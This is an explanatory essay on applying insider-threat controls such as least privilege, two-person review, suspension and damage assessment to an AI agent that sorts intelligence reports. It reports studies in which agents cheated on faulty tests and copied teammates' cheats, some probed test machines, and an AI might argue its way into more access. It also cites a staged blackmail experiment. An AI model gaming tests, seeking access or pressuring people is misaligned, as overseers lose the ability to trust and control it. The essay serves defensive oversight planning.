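Least privilege is easier to apply to the sorter than to a clerk. The agency can let the sorter read, label and forward reports without letting it delete them or connect outside the network, and doesn't have to worry about offending it with these restrictions. The agency can also erase the sorter's working memory after each batch, whereas a clerk who changes jobs still remembers what she read.

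An AI system's permissions shouldn't grow without a decision. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI system might persuade a manager to give it more access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. An employee can make the same argument. In both cases, someone other than the manager of the employee or AI system should approve the request.

The need-to-know rule is harder to apply. The sorter has to read a report before it can decide who needs it, so it resembles a system administrator with access to everything on the network. An agency could run a separate copy of the sorter for each compartment, with no shared memory. A user without access to a report could also ask the sorter to summarize it, so the system should check the user's permissions at every request.

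The two-person rule changes most, because it works best when the two checkers are independent. If a second copy of the sorter approves the first copy's decisions, a fault in their shared weights could affect both, and the second check might add almost nothing. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, much as colleagues notice each other's behaviour. Different models may still share mistakes learned from similar training data, so a person should approve the rare actions that could do the most damage, such as sending a thousand reports to a new destination.

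### Cheating that spreads between agents

In early 2025, Martin and Mercer wrote that AI systems generally didn't interact with one another. Many now work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied whether one agent's cheating affects the rest, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

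When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw cheating the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

In one experiment, rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. Seeing the cheat may have shown them a method that worked, even if the reviewer had rejected it.

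Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In the large networks, 30 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent when those agents posted warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although it cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's test. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, since none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to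 a second problem.

In the study, the reviewer that caught 171 of the 172 cheats was the same model as the agents it was reviewing. This suggests that a copy can be a better check than the argument about shared weights implies, although the study doesn't measure whether copies share faults. As a reviewer, a model may recognise misconduct that it would commit as a worker, especially when the rule is clear. A copy would probably find it harder to notice a bias that the model doesn't treat as misconduct, such as undervaluing reports from one region.

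Vaid's results are a reason to test the sorter in the team where it will work, because a clean record earned working alone may not last there. An agency could also keep rejected work out of the records that other agents read, though Vaid notes that nobody has tested whether that stops the spread.

### Deterring and suspending it

Unlike employees, the sorter has no wages, reputation or freedom to lose. A threat might still affect what it does, because instructions influence models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

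This large drop may owe more to the clearer rules than to the threat, since the strictest instructions contained both. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter sets of instructions. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers. An agency should state its rules and the consequences clearly, but it shouldn't rely on a warning to stop an agent from breaking them.

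Martin and Mercer want to deter people from planting or manipulating an AI system by making hostile states and criminals believe that an agency would detect and expose any attempt. This use of deterrence carries over better, because those people still have something to lose.

Suspension is simpler for an agent than for a person. The sorter loses no pay and suffers no disgrace, so a mistaken suspension only disrupts the work. Suppose having staff sort the urgent reports for a day costs $5,000, and the possible harm is $5 million, as in the earlier employee example. Suspending the sorter is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 0.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the employee.

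If the fault is in the weights, the agency has to suspend every copy. Managers will hesitate if nothing else can do the work, so the agency needs trained clerks or a different model ready to take over. Before anyone repairs the sorter, investigators should save its weights, instructions, memory and logs, because a repair could destroy the evidence. They can then rerun the saved copy in isolation, which they could never do with a suspended clerk.

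An AI agent has no right of appeal, but someone should still be able to contest the decision. Pistillo and colleagues want rules for containing an agent, withdrawing its permissions and formally reviewing the case. The office that relies on the sorter is the obvious party to argue that an alarm was false, but it shouldn't decide the outcome because it also has a reason to play down real problems.

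### Reopening the work it shaped

Investigators assessing the damage done by a human spy mostly try to find out what the spy gave away. For a faulty AI system, Graves adds the question of what the system led the agency to believe. The closest human parallel she gives is Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who headed the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He could both steal secrets and influence how Britain and the United States understood the Soviet Union.

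The question will matter more as agencies give AI a larger part in analysis. Graves reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency planned to build AI "co-workers" into its analytic systems within a couple of years. Ellis expected them to help draft key judgements. A developer can correct a faulty model, but Graves points out that only the agency can recall an intelligence estimate or decide which secret operations a bad judgement affected.

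Graves gives no example of a model distorting a finished intelligence report, and she bases much of her case on human spies and Anthropic's staged blackmail experiment. Her proposal is still worth adopting before there is an example, because it takes little effort to record which reports the sorter handled and which judgements relied on them, and that information would be very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

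Suppose the agency learns that for six months the sorter has ranked reports about one port too low. The sorter has taken about 18 million actions in that time, far too many for people to review. But if the agency kept the original documents, it can run them through a corrected sorter and compare the rankings. If the two versions disagree on 1 per cent of the actions, 180,000 remain to review. Analysts could start with the reports about the port that colleagues never opened, then look for finished judgements that those reports might have changed.
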